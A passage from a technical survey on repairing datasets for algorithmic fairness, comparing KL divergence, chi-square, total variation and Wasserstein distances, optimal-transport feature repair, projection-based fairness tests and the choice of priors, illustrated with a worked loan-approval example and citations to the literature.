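p(A, approved)/0.6 − p(B, approved)/0.4 = 0.

This leaves the common approval rate free, but assumes that the group sizes are acceptable. If few members of B applied because the lender had a reputation for refusing them, the repaired file will still contain few members of B.

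Calmon and colleagues' random rule never changes anyone's group, so they can compare groups directly and still have a convex problem. Xiong and colleagues' weights can change the group totals, so the same comparison makes their feasible set non-convex. They could avoid this by setting the distance between groups to infinity, which would stop weight from moving between them.

On the loan file, it hardly matters which quantity is fixed. Fixing only the approval rate at 48% gives group A 61.0% of the weight, with a KL(p||q) of 0.0458. Fixing only the group shares gives an approval rate of 47.6%, with a KL(p||q) of 0.0460. On the file with approval rates of 98% and 2%, either restriction gives the table with equal groups and 50% approval, instead of one that almost deletes a group.

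### Searching over approval rates

A lender that does not want to fix either quantity can solve the problem for a series of target rates and keep the best result. FairWASP-PW, Xiong and colleagues' variant that compares groups with each other, takes this approach. The distributions that satisfy parity at a given target rate form a convex set, and the full set of parity distributions is the union of these sets.

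When some tolerance is allowed, comparing each group's rate with a target requires a stricter limit than comparing the groups with each other. If every group's rate is within a factor of 1 + ε′ of the target, two groups can differ by a factor of (1 + ε′)². Setting ε′ = √(1 + ε) − 1 keeps that difference within a factor of 1 + ε. For the 80% rule, ε is 0.25 and ε′ is about 0.118. Rates of 48% and 60%, for example, just meet this limit if the target is their geometric mean, about 53.7%.

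Xiong and colleagues search with the Nelder–Mead method, which compares results at a few trial points and moves away from the worst, but can stop at a local minimum. With a yes/no outcome, exact parity leaves only one number to search over, so a lender could instead try rates from 0% to 100% in small steps.

### Requirements that involve a model

Equal opportunity compares how often a model approves creditworthy applicants in each group, so the same records may satisfy it for one model but not another.

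With a fixed model, one can ask under which distributions it would be fair. Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, use the distance from the data to the nearest such distribution as a test of the model. Equal opportunity is again a condition on ratios:

p(model approves, creditworthy, A) / p(creditworthy, A) = p(model approves, creditworthy, B) / p(creditworthy, B).

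The set of distributions that satisfy equal opportunity is not convex. Taskesen and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to any change of group or true outcome, so only the features can change. This fixes the denominators of the two group averages being compared and makes the condition linear. Finding the new feature values can still be hard, because the model's output is usually not a convex function of the features. For logistic regression with Euclidean distance, they reduce the problem to a search over one number per record.

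Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, extend the approach to models that predict numbers. They fix the group shares in the same way, and require the average prediction or average error to be equal across groups. If the model is linear and the requirement concerns average predictions, the answer has a simple formula. The smallest average squared movement of the records is

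(gap in average predictions)² × (A's share) × (B's share) / (squared length of the model's coefficient vector).

If group A makes up 60% of the data and group B 40%, members of B move 1.5 times as far as members of A, because moving the smaller group adds less to the total distance. Matching the groups' whole distributions of predictions, not only their averages, would require a separate linear constraint for every possible value.

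If a lender trains a new model on records altered by these projections, its predictions will be different and might not meet the fairness condition. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* therefore uses a linear condition on the data instead, which requires truly positive records to have the same total weight in each group. The paper calls this condition a "reweighting surrogate", and it guarantees nothing about the classifier.

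The paper's corresponding condition for demographic parity only requires the groups to have equal total weights. A file with 50 applicants from each group and approval rates of 60% and 30% satisfies it, even though demographic parity normally means equal approval rates.

### Independence given legitimate factors

A more refined requirement than plain parity separates admissible attributes, such as qualifications, from inadmissible ones, such as a zip code that reveals race. The outcome must be independent of group among people with the same admissible attributes. Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026), in *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, use this definition for private synthetic data. For every value z of the admissible attributes, it requires

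p(group, outcome, z) × p(z) = p(group, z) × p(outcome, z).

This is the product condition again, once for every z. In *OTClean*, Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024) look for the random rule that satisfies it at the lowest transport cost. The objective is linear but the constraints are quadratic. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. They divide the unknowns into two halves, hold one half constant and solve a linear program for the other. They then swap the halves and repeat until the values settle, though the resulting solution may not be the best.

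The remedies for plain parity also work here if the lender applies them within each segment. It can set a target approval rate for each level of education, or fix the share of every combination of group and education. Calmon and colleagues allow for the first kind of constraint. The drawback is that someone must justify a separate target for every segment.

The law may prevent a model from using the group. Calmon and colleagues' guarantee then carries over to the model only if the new outcome is independent of group given all the new features. This requirement makes their otherwise convex problem non-convex. They suggest two options. One is to solve for the features and outcomes in turn, which may end in a local minimum. The other is to change only the features and keep the original relationship between features and outcome, which restores convexity, but the problem may then have no solution.

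### Overlapping groups

Using several protected attributes creates more groups but no new kind of constraint. With k yes/no attributes, there are 2k groups if the lender considers each attribute separately, and 2^k if it considers every combination.

| Protected attributes | Groups, one attribute at a time | Groups, all combinations | Pairs of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
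| 3 | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 496 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

Checking each attribute separately can hide large gaps between subgroups. Suppose white men, white women, black men and black women apply in equal numbers, with approval rates of 60%, 30%, 30% and 60%. Both sexes and both races have an approval rate of 45%, so checking sex and race separately shows no gap.

With a fixed target, a tolerance on approval rates takes two inequalities per group. Comparing every pair of groups takes far more, as Calmon and colleagues point out. A lender that fixes the group shares can avoid this by adding one unknown, m, and requiring every group's approval rate to lie between m and 1.25m. This is equivalent to applying the 80% rule to every pair, but takes only two inequalities per group. The number of groups still doubles with each added binary attribute.

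### When no distribution qualifies

The allowed set can be empty even when it is convex. In reweighting, the most common cause is a cell with no records, such as when a group has no approvals.

Small groups make empty cells likely even without discrimination. Five yes/no attributes divide 100 applicants into 32 groups of about three people each. If the lender approved each applicant at random with probability 48%, a group of three would have a one in four chance of containing only approvals or only refusals.

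Targets for averages can also conflict, unless the prior covers the whole domain, as Celis and colleagues' prior does. Weights on observed records can only produce weighted averages of those records. If every approved applicant in the dataset has a steady income, no weights can give both a 60% approval rate and a 50% share of steady incomes.

Linear constraints make such failures easy to diagnose. A linear programming solver can prove that no solution exists by finding a combination of constraints that contradict each other. When a local search fails on a non-convex problem, the user can't tell whether the constraints conflict or the search started in the wrong place. Once a conflict is found, the lender can merge small groups, permit changes to the records or loosen the tolerance, although loosening the tolerance cannot fill an empty cell.

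## Choosing the distance

Many distributions usually satisfy the fairness constraints, and the choice of distance determines which one the lender gets. In the loan table, this choice determines whether the repair removes approvals from group A, adds approvals to group B, or does both.

### One free approval rate

Keep the groups at 60% and 40% of the file and require the same approval rate r in both, so that r is the only free number. Write w for a group's share of the file and a for its original approval rate, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. With the new distribution first, the KL divergence is

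KL(p||q) = Σ w [ r log( r / a ) + (1 − r) log( (1 − r) / (1 − a) ) ],

where the sum runs over the two groups. At the minimum the derivative with respect to r is zero, which gives

log( r / (1 − r) ) = Σ w log( a / (1 − a) ).

Both sides are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of refusal. KL(p||q) therefore averages the groups' log-odds, weighted by group size. The average is 0.6 × 0.405 + 0.4 × (−0.847) = −0.096, which corresponds to an approval rate of 47.6%.

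With the prior first, the only part of the divergence that depends on r is

−Σ w [ a log r + (1 − a) log(1 − r) ],

and setting its derivative to zero gives r = Σ w a. KL(q||p) averages the rates themselves, so r is 48% and the result is Kamiran and Calders' reweighed table. This table is still the nearest one under KL(q||p) if the group shares can change. For any p in which group and outcome are independent, KL(q||p) is the sum of three terms: the mutual information between group and outcome in the original file, the divergence between the old and new group shares, and the divergence between the old and new overall approval rates. The first term is 0.0442 for the loan file whatever p is, and the other two vanish only if p keeps the original shares and rate. Reweighing only comes close to the optimum under KL(p||q), but it is exactly optimal with the order reversed.

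The chi-square distance, Σ (p − q)²/q, becomes Σ w (r − a)² / ( a(1 − a) ). Minimising it also averages the rates, but with weights w / ( a(1 − a) ), which are 2.50 for A and 1.90 for B. The result, 47.0%, is close to the KL result because KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance when two distributions are close. For the table with a 47.6% approval rate, half the chi-square distance is 0.049 and KL(p||q) is 0.046. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) uses this approximation to turn a difficult fairness problem into a quadratic one.

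Total variation behaves differently. It equals

0.6 × |r − 0.6| + 0.4 × |r − 0.3|.

Between 30% and 60%, each extra point of r reduces the distance by 0.6 points for group A and increases it by 0.4 points for group B, so the distance is smallest at r = 60%. This is the weighted median of the two rates, which with two groups is the larger group's rate. The distance is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Twelve refusals in group B become approvals, and nothing changes for group A.

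| Distance | Common approval rate | Approvals in A (36 before) | Approvals in B (12 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, new distribution first | 47.6% | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| KL, prior first | 48.0% | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Chi-square | 47.0% | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| TV | 60.0% | 36 | 24 |

Minimising TV raises B's approval rate here only because A is the larger group. If A had 40 applicants and B had 60, with the same approval rates as before, it would instead cut A's rate to 30%. Twelve of A's 24 approvals would become refusals, and no one in B would gain. With groups of equal size, every rate from 30% to 60% minimises TV, so a small change in the data near that point can have a large effect. If A's share of applicants falls from 51% to 49%, the rate that minimises TV drops from 60% to 30%, while the rate that minimises KL(p||q) drops only from 44.8% to 44.2%. A lender that wants to help B without taking approvals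 from A should make that a constraint, because minimising TV does not reliably achieve it.

The other distances give similar common rates only when the gap between the groups is moderate. Suppose the lender had approved 90% of A and 1% of B, again with 60% of applicants in A. The common rate would be 54.4% under KL(q||p), 37.3% under KL(p||q) and 13.6% under chi-square. The last two are lower because they heavily penalise raising a very small probability by a large factor, which limits how many approvals are added to a group that had almost none.

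The Wasserstein distance gives the same answer as TV if every change of outcome costs 1 and nobody changes group. But the lender can set different costs for approving a refused applicant and refusing an approved one. If the first cost is more than 1.5 times the second, the optimum switches from 60% to 30%. A lender that considers a bad loan twice as costly as a lost customer would therefore cut A's rate and leave B's alone.

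### A fixed rate leaves only the spread within cells

If the lender also sets the target rate at 48%, the four cell totals are fixed at 28.8 and 31.2 for group A and 19.2 and 20.8 for group B. The distance then affects only how each total is spread over the applicants in that cell.

KL divergence and chi-square are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q f(p/q) for some convex function f. For smooth f, *Model Projection*, by Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues, derives a general formula for the nearest classifier under linear constraints. Applied to records, the formula multiplies each prior weight by a factor that depends only on the record's constraint values. The factor is exponential in a weighted sum of those values for KL(p||q) and the reciprocal of such a sum for KL(q||p). For chi-square the factor is linear in the values, so it can reach zero and delete a record. The theorem in *Model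 Projection* excludes such cases.

If the constraints involve only group and outcome, each cell has one factor, so chi-square and both versions of KL give the same weights once the cell totals are fixed.

TV has many equally good solutions. The approved members of B need 7.2 units of extra weight between them, and TV doesn't depend on who gets it as long as nobody in the cell loses any. If one applicant had a weight of 8.2 and the other eleven stayed at 1, TV would still be 0.144, but KL(p||q) would rise from 0.046 to 0.128. Many linear programming solvers return corner solutions, which tend to be lopsided in this way, so a lender using TV should add a second criterion to break ties.

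Minimising the Wasserstein distance favours moving weight between similar records. Suppose that all refused members of A earn $20,000, while half of the approved members earn $30,000 and half earn $60,000. The distance between two records is 1 if their outcomes differ, plus 1 for each $10,000 of difference in income. Approved members who earn $30,000 are then at distance 2 from the refused members, and those who earn $60,000 are at distance 5. All 7.2 units therefore come from the approved members who earn $30,000, who lose 40% of their weight, while the higher earners lose none. Minimising KL divergence would take 20% from both groups.

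In this example, the Wasserstein repair lowers the average income in group A from $35,000 to $33,800, while the KL repair lowers it to $32,000. But the Wasserstein repair makes all its changes among the lower-earning approved applicants, and group A appears to face a stricter income requirement in the new data. Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling also concentrates changes on borderline cases and gave better trade-offs than uniform weights, but it does not use the Wasserstein distance.

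### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence has the best-developed theory. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszar (1975) studied projections onto convex sets under KL(p||q), often called information projections. He proved that a projection exists if the set is closed and contains a distribution with finite divergence from q.

His central result resembles Pythagoras' theorem. If linear equations define the allowed set, the domain is finite and p\* is the projection, then every allowed p at a finite divergence from q satisfies

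KL(p||q) = KL(p||p\*) + KL(p\*||q).

In the loan table, with the group shares fixed, the projection p\* has an approval rate of 47.6%. Let p be the table that approves 60% of both groups. Its divergence from the original file is 0.0768, its divergence from p\* is 0.0308, and the divergence of p\* from the file is 0.0460. The last two sum to the first, as the equation requires. For convex sets in general, including those with tolerances, the first can be larger than the sum of the other two but never smaller.

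The identity lets a lender repair data in stages. If the data department projects the loan file onto parity with fixed group shares and a regional office later adds a requirement about incomes, the office can start from the repaired file and reach the same distribution as by projecting the original onto both requirements at once. Csiszar also used the identity to prove that imposing linear constraints one at a time, in rotation, converges to the projection onto all of them. TV offers no such guarantee, since several distributions may be equally near the original and the second stage could start from any of them.

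A solver can also report how much the repair changed the data without extra computation. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* shows that the divergence, which measures this change, is the negative of the dual's minimum value, and the solver has already computed that minimum.

Another argument for KL-divergence is based on information loss. *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021) treats the fair projection as an idealised, unbiased version of reality and interprets KL(projection||model) as the information lost by using the biased model in its place. This argument has the same weakness as Jiang and Nachum's assumption about true labels, because nothing guarantees that the nearest fair distribution is the unbiased one.

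One must also choose the order of the distance's arguments. The same paper rejects the reverse order as "much less practical to compute" for its network models. For plain parity on a table, however, the reverse order is simpler, because the solution is Kamiran and Calders' formula.

The main objection to KL(p||q) is that it confines p to the prior's support. If the lender had approved nobody in B and the group shares were fixed, the only fair table with a finite divergence would be the one in which the lender refuses everybody. KL divergence is also not a metric, even when its two directions are added together.

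### The case for total variation

TV has the clearest meaning. If the TV distance between two datasets is 0.12, the probability of any event differs between them by at most 12 percentage points. The event could be that an applicant is approved, that an applicant is a young woman with two previous loans, or that a particular model misclassifies the applicant. TV is the smallest bound that holds for every event. For example, when the repair raises the approval rates of both groups in the loan file to 60%, the overall approval rate rises by exactly 12 points.

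A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee, because TV is at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.046 this bound is 0.152, and the actual TV distance of the 47.6% table is 0.145. A small TV distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence, which can be infinite even when two distributions are very close in TV.

TV also measures how well the features reveal someone's group. Suppose a classifier tries to guess the group from the features, and its error rate is averaged over the two groups. The lowest possible error is

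½ × (1 − TV between the two groups' feature distributions),

as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove. If TV is 0, guessing is no better than tossing a coin, and if TV is 1, a classifier can identify every person's group. They consider TV the natural distance for fairness but find it hard to compute. One difficulty is that if no two people have exactly the same income, the TV distance between two samples of incomes is 1, even if both come from the same population.

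Total variation distance ignores how similar two values are, so changing an applicant's income by $100 counts as much as changing it by $100,000. Calmon and colleagues use distortion penalties to specify which changes are large.

### The case for the Wasserstein distance

Xiong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it limits changes in the averages of functions that vary gradually between records. This limit is tight, as is TV's limit on changes in the probabilities of events. The Wasserstein distance suits a credit score that rises gradually with income better than a decision with a sharp cut-off, where a tiny change in income can turn a refusal into an approval. TV also covers sharp decisions, but only because it treats every change to a record as equally large.

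The drawback is that someone must set the cost of every possible move. Even the choice of units affects it: measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes it a thousand times less important relative to age. Xiong and colleagues rescale the attributes to a common spread, which removes the effect of units but assumes that a typical difference in age matters as much as a typical difference in income. They leave the effect of other costs to future work.

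Assigning infinite costs to changes of group or outcome, as Taskesen and colleagues do, avoids part of the problem. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes this convention as "absolute trust" in both. The convention makes sense when testing a model's predictions, but it would make repairing the loan file impossible, because the cell totals could never change. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are sound, which is often in doubt.

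### Repairing features by optimal transport

One can also use the Wasserstein distance to alter the features so that their distribution is the same in both groups. Any model that uses only the altered features then gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. The recorded outcomes can stay as they are.

The method moves both groups to a common distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues use the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the two groups, weighted by their size. For a single feature, it is calculated by matching people of the same rank in each group and taking the weighted average of their values. Suppose incomes in group A are $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000 in equal numbers, and incomes in group B are $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the repaired incomes are $26,000, $42,000 and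 $58,000 in both groups. The middle income falls by $8,000 in A and rises by $12,000 in B.

The smaller group again moves further. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) instead moves both groups to the midpoint, so that their expected costs are equal. This raises the average squared movement by only 4% with a 60/40 split, but nearly triples it with a 90/10 split, because the large group now has to move half the distance instead of a tenth.

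The choice of barycentre also has a justification in terms of accuracy. del Barrio and colleagues compare the best possible classifier on the repaired features with the best one that knows the original features and the group. The increase in error is at most

2√2 × K × √(average squared movement),

where K measures how quickly the chance of a favourable outcome changes with the features. The barycentre minimises the movement and therefore this limit, although they point out that it is only an upper bound on the loss.

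In real data the groups usually differ in size, so their records cannot be paired one to one. If each record moves to the average of its destinations, the two repaired groups do not match exactly. del Barrio and colleagues solve this by splitting a record into several weighted copies, one for each destination. They tested these versions on Adult, using five numerical attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. The models were trained on original records, and only the test records were repaired. The ratio below is women's rate of predicted high income divided by men's.

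| Repair | Logistic regression, error | Ratio | Random forest, error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each attribute separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| One destination per record | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting records achieved parity while barely raising the error rate of logistic regression, but the random forest's error rate rose by nearly four percentage points. If about 24% of these people have high incomes, as in the full dataset, the forest lost about half of its accuracy advantage over always predicting a low income. Like Calmon and colleagues' random rule, the method is also hard to apply because the lender must know each new applicant's group and alter their features.

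Partial repairs that reduce the Wasserstein distance equally can affect TV very differently. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $50,000 and $60,000 in group A and between $20,000 and $30,000 in group B. One option is to move everyone 60% of the way to the barycentre. Another is to repair each record completely with probability 60% and otherwise leave it alone. Both reduce the difference in average income, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the groups, from $30,000 to $12,000. Under the first option, the two income ranges still don't overlap, so anyone can tell the groups apart and TV remains 1. Under the second, TV falls to 0.4.

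del Barrio and colleagues recommend the random version. On Adult, logistic regression reached their fairness target, based on the 80% rule, with 30% of records repaired at random, at an error of 20.7%. Moving every record part of the way required 55% of the full distance and gave an error of 21.4%. For random forests, both versions needed a setting of 50%, and the random repair had the lower error, at 19.3% against 20.8%. At higher settings, however, moving everyone part of the way made the forest's predictions fairer.

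The original method matches only the records in the file, so it cannot transform the records of people who apply later. Solving the problem again for every new batch takes a lot of computation. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, therefore extend the matching to a smooth rule that covers new records. With one feature, the rule never reverses the order of two people in the same group, and with several features it preserves a generalised form of that order. They apply the rule to simulated data and to German Credit, and they assume that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones.

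### Testing a model by its distance from fairness

Projection tests measure the distance from the data to the nearest distribution under which the model would be fair, and test whether chance could explain that distance. Taskesen and colleagues developed such a test for classifiers, and Li and colleagues developed one for regression models.

In simulations with linear regression, Li and colleagues' test took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds for a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times. Their test also raised fewer false alarms, but was slightly worse at detecting unfairness in small samples. They then tested six models that predicted the final grades of Portuguese secondary school pupils. All six showed a significant difference between girls and boys in Portuguese, but none did in mathematics. Significance depends on how much the predictions vary as well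 as on the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.07 grade points was significant for one model in Portuguese, while a gap of 0.09 was not for another in mathematics.

The projection also shows how the data would have to change for the model to be fair. Li and colleagues used this to study a model of house prices in Boston, comparing areas with high and low air pollution. They ranked the features by how much each helped close the gap in predicted prices. The share of "lower status" residents came first by a wide margin, followed by distance to employment centres. They concluded that these features drive the unfairness.

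That conclusion depends on the distance. For a linear model with Euclidean distance, the smallest repair changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient. Each feature's contribution to the change in the prediction is therefore proportional to the square of its coefficient, even if the polluted and clean areas don't differ in that feature. Recording a feature in different units would change the ranking of features by contribution, so the ranking shows which features the model is most sensitive to, not where the gap comes from.

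Chen and colleagues developed a test that also requires the decisions to produce a minimum average benefit. It measures fairness at every cut-off, since a scoring model can satisfy parity at one cut-off and violate it at another. The average parity gap over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 equals the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores. Their test therefore uses one Wasserstein distance to define fairness and another to measure how far the data are from meeting that definition.

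### A missing experiment

No experiment in this literature appears to vary only the distance used to repair a dataset while holding the prior, constraints and learning algorithm constant. Xiong and colleagues compare FairWASP with other complete methods, which differ from it in much more than the distance. Calmon and colleagues used KL divergence for COMPAS in their preprint and total variation distance in the conference paper, but they also changed the protected attributes.

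The closest work concerns models. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu et al., 2022) corrects a classifier's outputs by projection, using either KL divergence or cross-entropy, which here is KL with the arguments reversed. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) penalises a model during training for its distance from the nearest fair model, and offers more than one divergence for measuring that distance. Neither approach would show how a new model behaves after training on data repaired in different ways.

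If such an experiment fixed the cell totals and its constraints involved only group and outcome, both versions of KL and chi-square would all produce the same set of weights, so there would be nothing to compare. If the approval rate were free, TV could produce a very different rate from KL divergence, and the difference in rates alone might explain any difference between the trained models. The most informative experiment would fix the cell totals and compare KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance under several transport costs.

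## Choosing the prior

Keeping the repaired data close to a prior is only worthwhile if the prior is a good one. Choosing a prior means making an assumption about the world, and that assumption remains in the repaired data wherever the constraints don't override it. For the loan file, the priors differ most clearly in their odds ratio, which is group A's odds of approval divided by group B's.

| Prior | What the lender assumes | Odds ratio |
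|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | The data are right except where a constraint changes them | 3.5 |
| Reweighted records | Group and outcome should be unrelated, but the records within each cell are right | 1 |
| Uniform distribution | Nothing is known, so no attribute is related to any other | 1 |
| Half raw sample, half uniform | The data are right but deserve only half the weight | 1.8 |
| Outside reference, such as a census | Another source describes the population better than the file does | Depends on the source |

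The reweighted prior gives every approved member of group B the same extra weight, which assumes that the people the lender should have approved resemble the twelve it did approve. If the lender held group B to a higher standard, those twelve are probably unusually strong applicants, and the repaired data will exaggerate how strong approved members of B normally are.

### Why odds ratios survive the optimisation

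The maximum entropy method left the odds ratio at 3.5 when its prior was the raw loan file. Whenever the constraints fix only the averages of single attributes, the distribution that minimises KL(p||q) keeps the prior's odds ratio between any two attributes, among records that agree on all the others.

To see why, take two yes/no attributes and hold the rest constant. Write p(1,0) for the probability of the record with a "yes" on the first attribute and a "no" on the second. The solution multiplies a record's prior probability by a factor a for a "yes" on the first attribute, a factor b for a "yes" on the second, and a factor k that covers everything else:

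p(1,1) = k a b q(1,1), p(1,0) = k a q(1,0), p(0,1) = k b q(0,1), p(0,0) = k q(0,0).

The odds ratio is therefore

p(1,1) p(0,0) / ( p(1,0) p(0,1) ) = k² a b q(1,1) q(0,0) / ( k² a b q(1,0) q(0,1) ),

and all the factors cancel. Naszodi (2023), in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, reaches the same result for a table of four cells by a different route. Once the row and column totals are fixed, such a table has one free number, and setting the derivative of the divergence to zero makes the two odds ratios equal. *Iterative Scaling in Curved Exponential Families* (2013) extends the result to generalised odds ratios in larger tables.

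The next table applies this to the loan file, with the overall approval rate held at 48%.

| Prior | Target for B's share | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Statistical rate | Representation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Raw sample | 50% | 63.1% | 32.9% | 0.52 | 1 |
| Reweighted records | 40% | 48% | 48% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted records | 50% | 48% | 48% | 1 | 1 |

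The target controls the representation rate and the prior controls the statistical rate, almost independently. Combining the reweighted prior with the original group shares gives exactly Kamiran and Calders' table.

### Why parity can still drift

The result guarantees unchanged odds ratios only among records that agree on every other attribute. Parity depends on the table of group and outcome across all records, and the odds ratio in that table can change.

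Odds ratios explain the gap that appeared in the earlier example with a column for steady income. In the reweighted records, group A's odds of approval are 1.8 times group B's among applicants with a steady income but 0.2 times group B's among those without one, and these differences happen to cancel. The optimisation preserves both ratios, but a higher target for steady income gives more weight to applicants with one, among whom group A does better, so the differences no longer cancel.

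*An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine* (2013) describes the opposite case in software that reasons from evidence to conclusions. Two pieces of evidence can be unrelated in the full table but related in a smaller table that omits some attributes, and the paper warns that one cannot predict which associations will appear.

Some priors guarantee parity for every target. If group is independent of all the other attributes taken together in the prior, it stays independent in the solution, because the solution only multiplies in a separate factor for group. But the lender would then have to assume that the two groups have the same incomes, jobs and debts, which is usually false and a much stronger assumption than equal approval rates.

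### Tests of different priors, targets and mixing weights

In the appendices to their paper, Celis and colleagues tested six combinations of prior and target vector on Adult and COMPAS. Each prior blended the uniform distribution with either the raw or the reweighted records, and each was paired with three target vectors: the averages in the data, the balanced target and the reweighted target. They also varied the mixing weight C, the uniform distribution's share of the prior.

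The results follow the pattern in the loan table. On both datasets, the reweighted records gave a higher statistical rate than the raw records. On the small COMPAS dataset, the balanced and reweighted targets brought the representation rate close to 1. Reweighted records achieved parity with either the data's own averages or the balanced target, but only the balanced target also made the groups equal in size. However, it moved the result further from the original data, with a higher KL divergence than targets that keep the data's averages.

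C had little effect on the statistical rate of the COMPAS data when the blend used reweighted records, because both parts of that blend satisfy parity. Decision trees trained on the data became slightly fairer as C rose. On Adult, even the blend with raw records produced roughly equal predictions.

Dilution probably explains that last result. Mixing the raw loan file half and half with the uniform distribution lowers the odds ratio from 3.5 to 1.8. With equal groups and 48% approval as targets, the statistical rate rises from 0.52 to 0.74, although the mixing corrects nothing specific to group B. The same dilution weakens relationships that a lender wants to keep. In the steady-income example, group A's odds of approval are 9 times as high with a steady income as without one, but only 2.8 times as high in the blend.

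Accuracy fell sharply as C approached 1. Celis and colleagues describe C = 1 as sampling uniformly from the domain, but the targets would still apply, so each attribute would keep its required average and lose only its relationships with the others. A tree trained on such data can learn how common an outcome is but not who is likely to have it. *SPEW* (2017), which describes a project to generate synthetic populations, similarly notes that fitting to known totals without individual records assumes that all characteristics are independent.

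At lower values of C, the choice of prior and target made no significant difference to accuracy on the small COMPAS dataset. Celis and colleagues call this surprising, because some of the distributions were much further from the raw data than others. On Adult, the raw records gave more accurate trees, as expected, since the test records contain the original income gap. A second classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, showed the same trends on COMPAS but was less fair at small values of C. Celis and colleagues conclude that a low to medium C probably gives the best balance.

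### "Uniform" depends on how the attributes are coded

A uniform distribution depends on how someone divided the attributes into categories, so it is not a neutral starting point. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of an object about which we know nothing. If the only attribute is whether it is colourful, maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If we instead describe the object by three yes/no attributes, red, blue and green, and call it colourful if it has at least one of them, seven of the eight combinations qualify. The probability rises to 7/8, although we have learned nothing about the object.

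The categories in the Adult dataset have similar effects. Celis and colleagues divide age into seven bands, the highest being 70 and over, and education into nine, the highest being more than 12 years. Under a uniform distribution over these bands, one person in seven is at least 70, and eight in nine have at most 12 years of education.

The target vector corrects these shares, but not the relationships between variables, which the coding also affects. Suppose the prior is an equal blend of the raw loan file and the uniform distribution, and the lender starts to record two kinds of refusal, each accounting for half the refusals in each group. The approval rate in the uniform part falls from a half to a third. Although no application has changed, the blend's odds ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.0, and the statistical rate after optimisation falls from 0.74 to 0.70.

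Converting categories into yes/no columns can also put most of a uniform prior on impossible records. Celis and colleagues represent an attribute with three categories by three columns, exactly one of which must be "yes". A program that treated the columns as independent would allow all eight combinations, although only three describe a possible person. With two such attributes, as in the small COMPAS dataset, 9/64 or 14% of the uniform distribution would fall on possible records.

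Halpern and Koller show that a method that never depends on coding and also ignores irrelevant information yields essentially only the conclusions that follow logically from the constraints. It could not even treat two attributes as independent by default. As a compromise, they propose that the user specify which changes of coding should not affect the conclusions.

The lender could remove much of the blended prior's problem by replacing the uniform part with a distribution in which the attributes are independent but each category has its observed share. Splitting a category would then divide its share without changing the total. The computation would remain fast because the sum over the domain would still break into one factor per attribute, and Celis and colleagues note that their algorithm extends to other priors with this kind of structure. If the shares came from the reweighted records,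 the blend would already meet the reweighted target, so the optimisation would leave it unchanged and parity would hold exactly.

### Bringing in an outside reference

Survey statisticians were correcting samples with outside information long before work on algorithmic fairness began. They usually keep the sample as the prior and use the outside source for the targets. Fienberg's encyclopedia entry *Deming, W. Edwards* describes how the practice began at the US Census Bureau. In 1940 the bureau asked only a sample of people some of its questions, and needed the sample's totals to agree with those of the full census. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed minimising a chi-square-like distance, but the equations were too laborious to solve, so they suggested approximating the solution by scaling the rows of the table to their known totals, then the columns, and repeating until both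 fit.

This is iterative proportional fitting, also called raking. Here it is applied to the loan file, with equal groups and 48% approval as the known totals:

| Step | A, approved | A, refused | B, approved | B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 36 | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| Scale each group to 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Scale approvals to 48 and refusals to 52 | 32 | 18.9 | 16 | 33.1 |
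| Repeat until the totals settle | 31.6 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 33.6 |

Every raking step multiplies the top and bottom of the odds ratio by the same number, so the ratio stays at 3.5. The final approval rates are again 63.1% and 32.9%, because raking minimises KL(p||q). Deming and Stephan had posed a least-squares problem and apparently did not realise that their shortcut solved a different one. Stephan pointed this out in 1942. Fienberg gave a simple geometric proof that raking converges in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970).

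Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, generalised the idea in a report that preceded their well-known 1992 article. Each person k in a survey has a design weight d_k, which is 1 divided by the probability that the survey would include them. Calibration looks for new weights w_k as close as possible to the design weights that reproduce known population totals t:

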